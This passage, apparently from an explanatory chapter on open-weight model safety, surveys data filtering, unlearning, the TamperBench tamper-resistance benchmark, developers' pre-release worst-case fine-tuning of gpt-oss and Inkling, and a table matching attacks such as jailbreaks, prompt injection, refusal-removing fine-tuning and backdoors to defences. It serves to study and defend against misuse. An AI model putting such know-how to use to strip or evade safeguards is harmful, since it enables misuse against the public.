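Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well filtering works when dangerous and useful skills overlap, as they do in hacking and computer security.

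OpenAI had less success with milder filtering, which roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, and found little difference in biology. Half of a large collection may still contain most of the facts, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does show that filtering can vary widely in how much it removes.

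Other researchers are trying to control what a model can learn after release. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes unlearning that would prevent a model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training on clean data. Tse and colleagues describe confining an ability to a separate module during pre-training so that the developer can withhold the module at release. So far, researchers have demonstrated this approach only on a small scale.

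### TamperBench

Developers of defences usually choose their own attacks and metrics, so their claims are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their new defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred updates when other teams attack them.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test defences uniformly. They used 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five with added defences. They attacked each model in nine ways: six kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data, two on harmless data, and one attack on the model's internal representations. For each of the 189 model-attack pairs, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings.

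An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search could produce models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be useful. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% when the rule was removed.

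Each model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, the combination of jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had used on closed models. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. The same kind of fine-tuning raised the score to 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B.

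Two of the defended models show how much a defence can cost:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro before any attack | Harmfulness after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

CRL barely reduced the model's usefulness but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks, though it helped a little against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12 but lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 27 points. About eight of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format, and the rest to wrong answers. The usefulness rule compares each model with its own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model needed only about 16% to pass. An attacker would probably prefer an undefended model that still works.

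Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven published defences, including TAR and CRL, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of random guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after being attacked.

The defences worked better against weaker attacks. In one test, only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training stopped after 64 updates. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength version of this attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

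TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing. It leaves out defences that rely on the model's ignorance, so its results don't count against *Deep Ignorance*. But the evidence for that method comes mainly from the team that developed it, and the history of other defences is a good reason to want outside tests.

### What developers test before release

A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing, and trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking.

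Refusals fell to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one internal test and lower on the others. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas, and this helped it decide to release gpt-oss. The altered model was only slightly better at biology than existing open models, and the true difference was probably smaller because Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those models.

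Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar process for Inkling. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and used fine-tuning to look for the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Both decisions depended partly on comparison with models already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But each release raises the baseline for the next comparison, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one.

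A developer whose tests raise concerns can delay releasing the weights, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It released them on 28 August. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, say that vetted security partners tested the model first and that Z.AI released the weights once safety evaluations were complete.

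The delay gave defenders some time, but it doesn't seem to have produced durable refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor. A hosted model can also have filters that a downloaded one can't enforce, so the difference reflects where the defences are as well as how carefully each company trained its model.

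### Does raising the cost help?

This evidence can be read as showing that no defence in the weights has held against determined fine-tuning, so developers should assume that refusals will disappear. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Even thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Only one attacker also has to pay to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and point out that a capable group can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else. If the removal costs $50,000 and 10,000 people download the model, that is $5 per person.

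The other reading is that safeguards can prevent harm without being unbreakable. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 to rent at $4 an hour each. But the biology dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, had cost over $200,000 to build, and that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous text. An attacker who wanted dangerous text might need experts who are hard to hire.

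The strength of this argument depends on how easily attackers can get the text elsewhere. *Gradient Sealing* cites research suggesting that safeguarded models' answers can serve as training data for harmful abilities. An attacker can also put a textbook into the model's input, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the textbook could read it without the model's help.

The first reading is more convincing for refusals, because the model already has the ability and a few examples are enough to release it. TamperBench found no exception among 21 models. For specialised knowledge, the second reading has real support, but so far only from small models and multiple-choice tests. Filtering would probably be less effective for a model like GLM-5.3, whose dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

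Durable safeguards also protect people who mean no harm. The bank could fine-tune a filtered model on its customer chats without restoring the biology knowledge that filtering kept out.

### Access, attacks and defences

Releasing weights is irreversible, so choosing how much access to give is a defence. Thinking Machines Lab treats hosted fine-tuning as a step between ordinary API access and open weights. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider can still monitor its use, keep filters running and withdraw access. Hossain and colleagues add that defences that act during fine-tuning, or repair a model afterwards, need a provider who controls the process, so they don't apply to downloaded models.

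The table below lists the attacks that each kind of access allows and the defences that remain. Each defence reduces the risk without removing it.

| The attacker's access | Feasible attacks | Defences that still apply | Who must operate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing encrypted traffic | No-change: guessing the subject of a conversation | Padding, grouped tokens and dummy packets | The provider |
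| Planting text that the model reads | Input-change: indirect prompt injection | Filters, fixed plans, limits on the agent's actions, and adversarial training | The application's developer, and the model's developer for training |
| A text-only API | No-change: copying from ordinary answers. Input-change: jailbreaks and direct prompt injection | Account checks, filters, routing and adversarial training | The provider, with extra filters from the application's developer |
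| An API with token probabilities | The same, plus recovery of the last layer, better membership inference and guided prompt search | The same, plus limits on the probabilities | The provider |
| A fine-tuning service | The same as for the API, plus model-change: removing refusals or adding backdoors in the customer's version | Screening of training data, tests of the tuned model, filters and withdrawal of access | The provider |
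| Downloaded weights | All three classes, including inputs built from gradients, fine-tuning and direct edits | Filtered pre-training data, and weakly, tamper-resistant training | The developer, before release |
| Control of training data | Model-change: poisoning and backdoors | Data cleaning, backdoor scans and checks on outputs or actions | The model's developer, and anyone who deploys the model |

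If the bank rents a closed model through a text-only API, a customer can copy the model's skills or keep rewriting a jailbreak, but can't use any attack that needs token scores, gradients or the weights. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can update the filters or retrain the model for every customer at once. The bank can add its own filters and limit what the chatbot may do, but it depends on the provider for everything that involves the weights.

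An attacker who has downloaded the weights can get exact probabilities and gradients and has full control of their copy, without a provider monitoring them. The only defences within the model that still work are choices the developer made before release, especially what it left out of the training data. Others can make misuse harder outside the model. Hosting sites can remove versions without safeguards, though not the copies people already have, and companies that make DNA to order can check the orders they receive.

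If the bank builds its chatbot on an open-weight model, its customers still have text-only access to that chatbot. A fraudster who has practised on a copy of the base model still has to get the attack past the bank's filters. The bank, instead of a provider, now has to run those filters and watch accounts. It also has to install repairs, because the original developer can publish corrected weights but can't make anyone use them.
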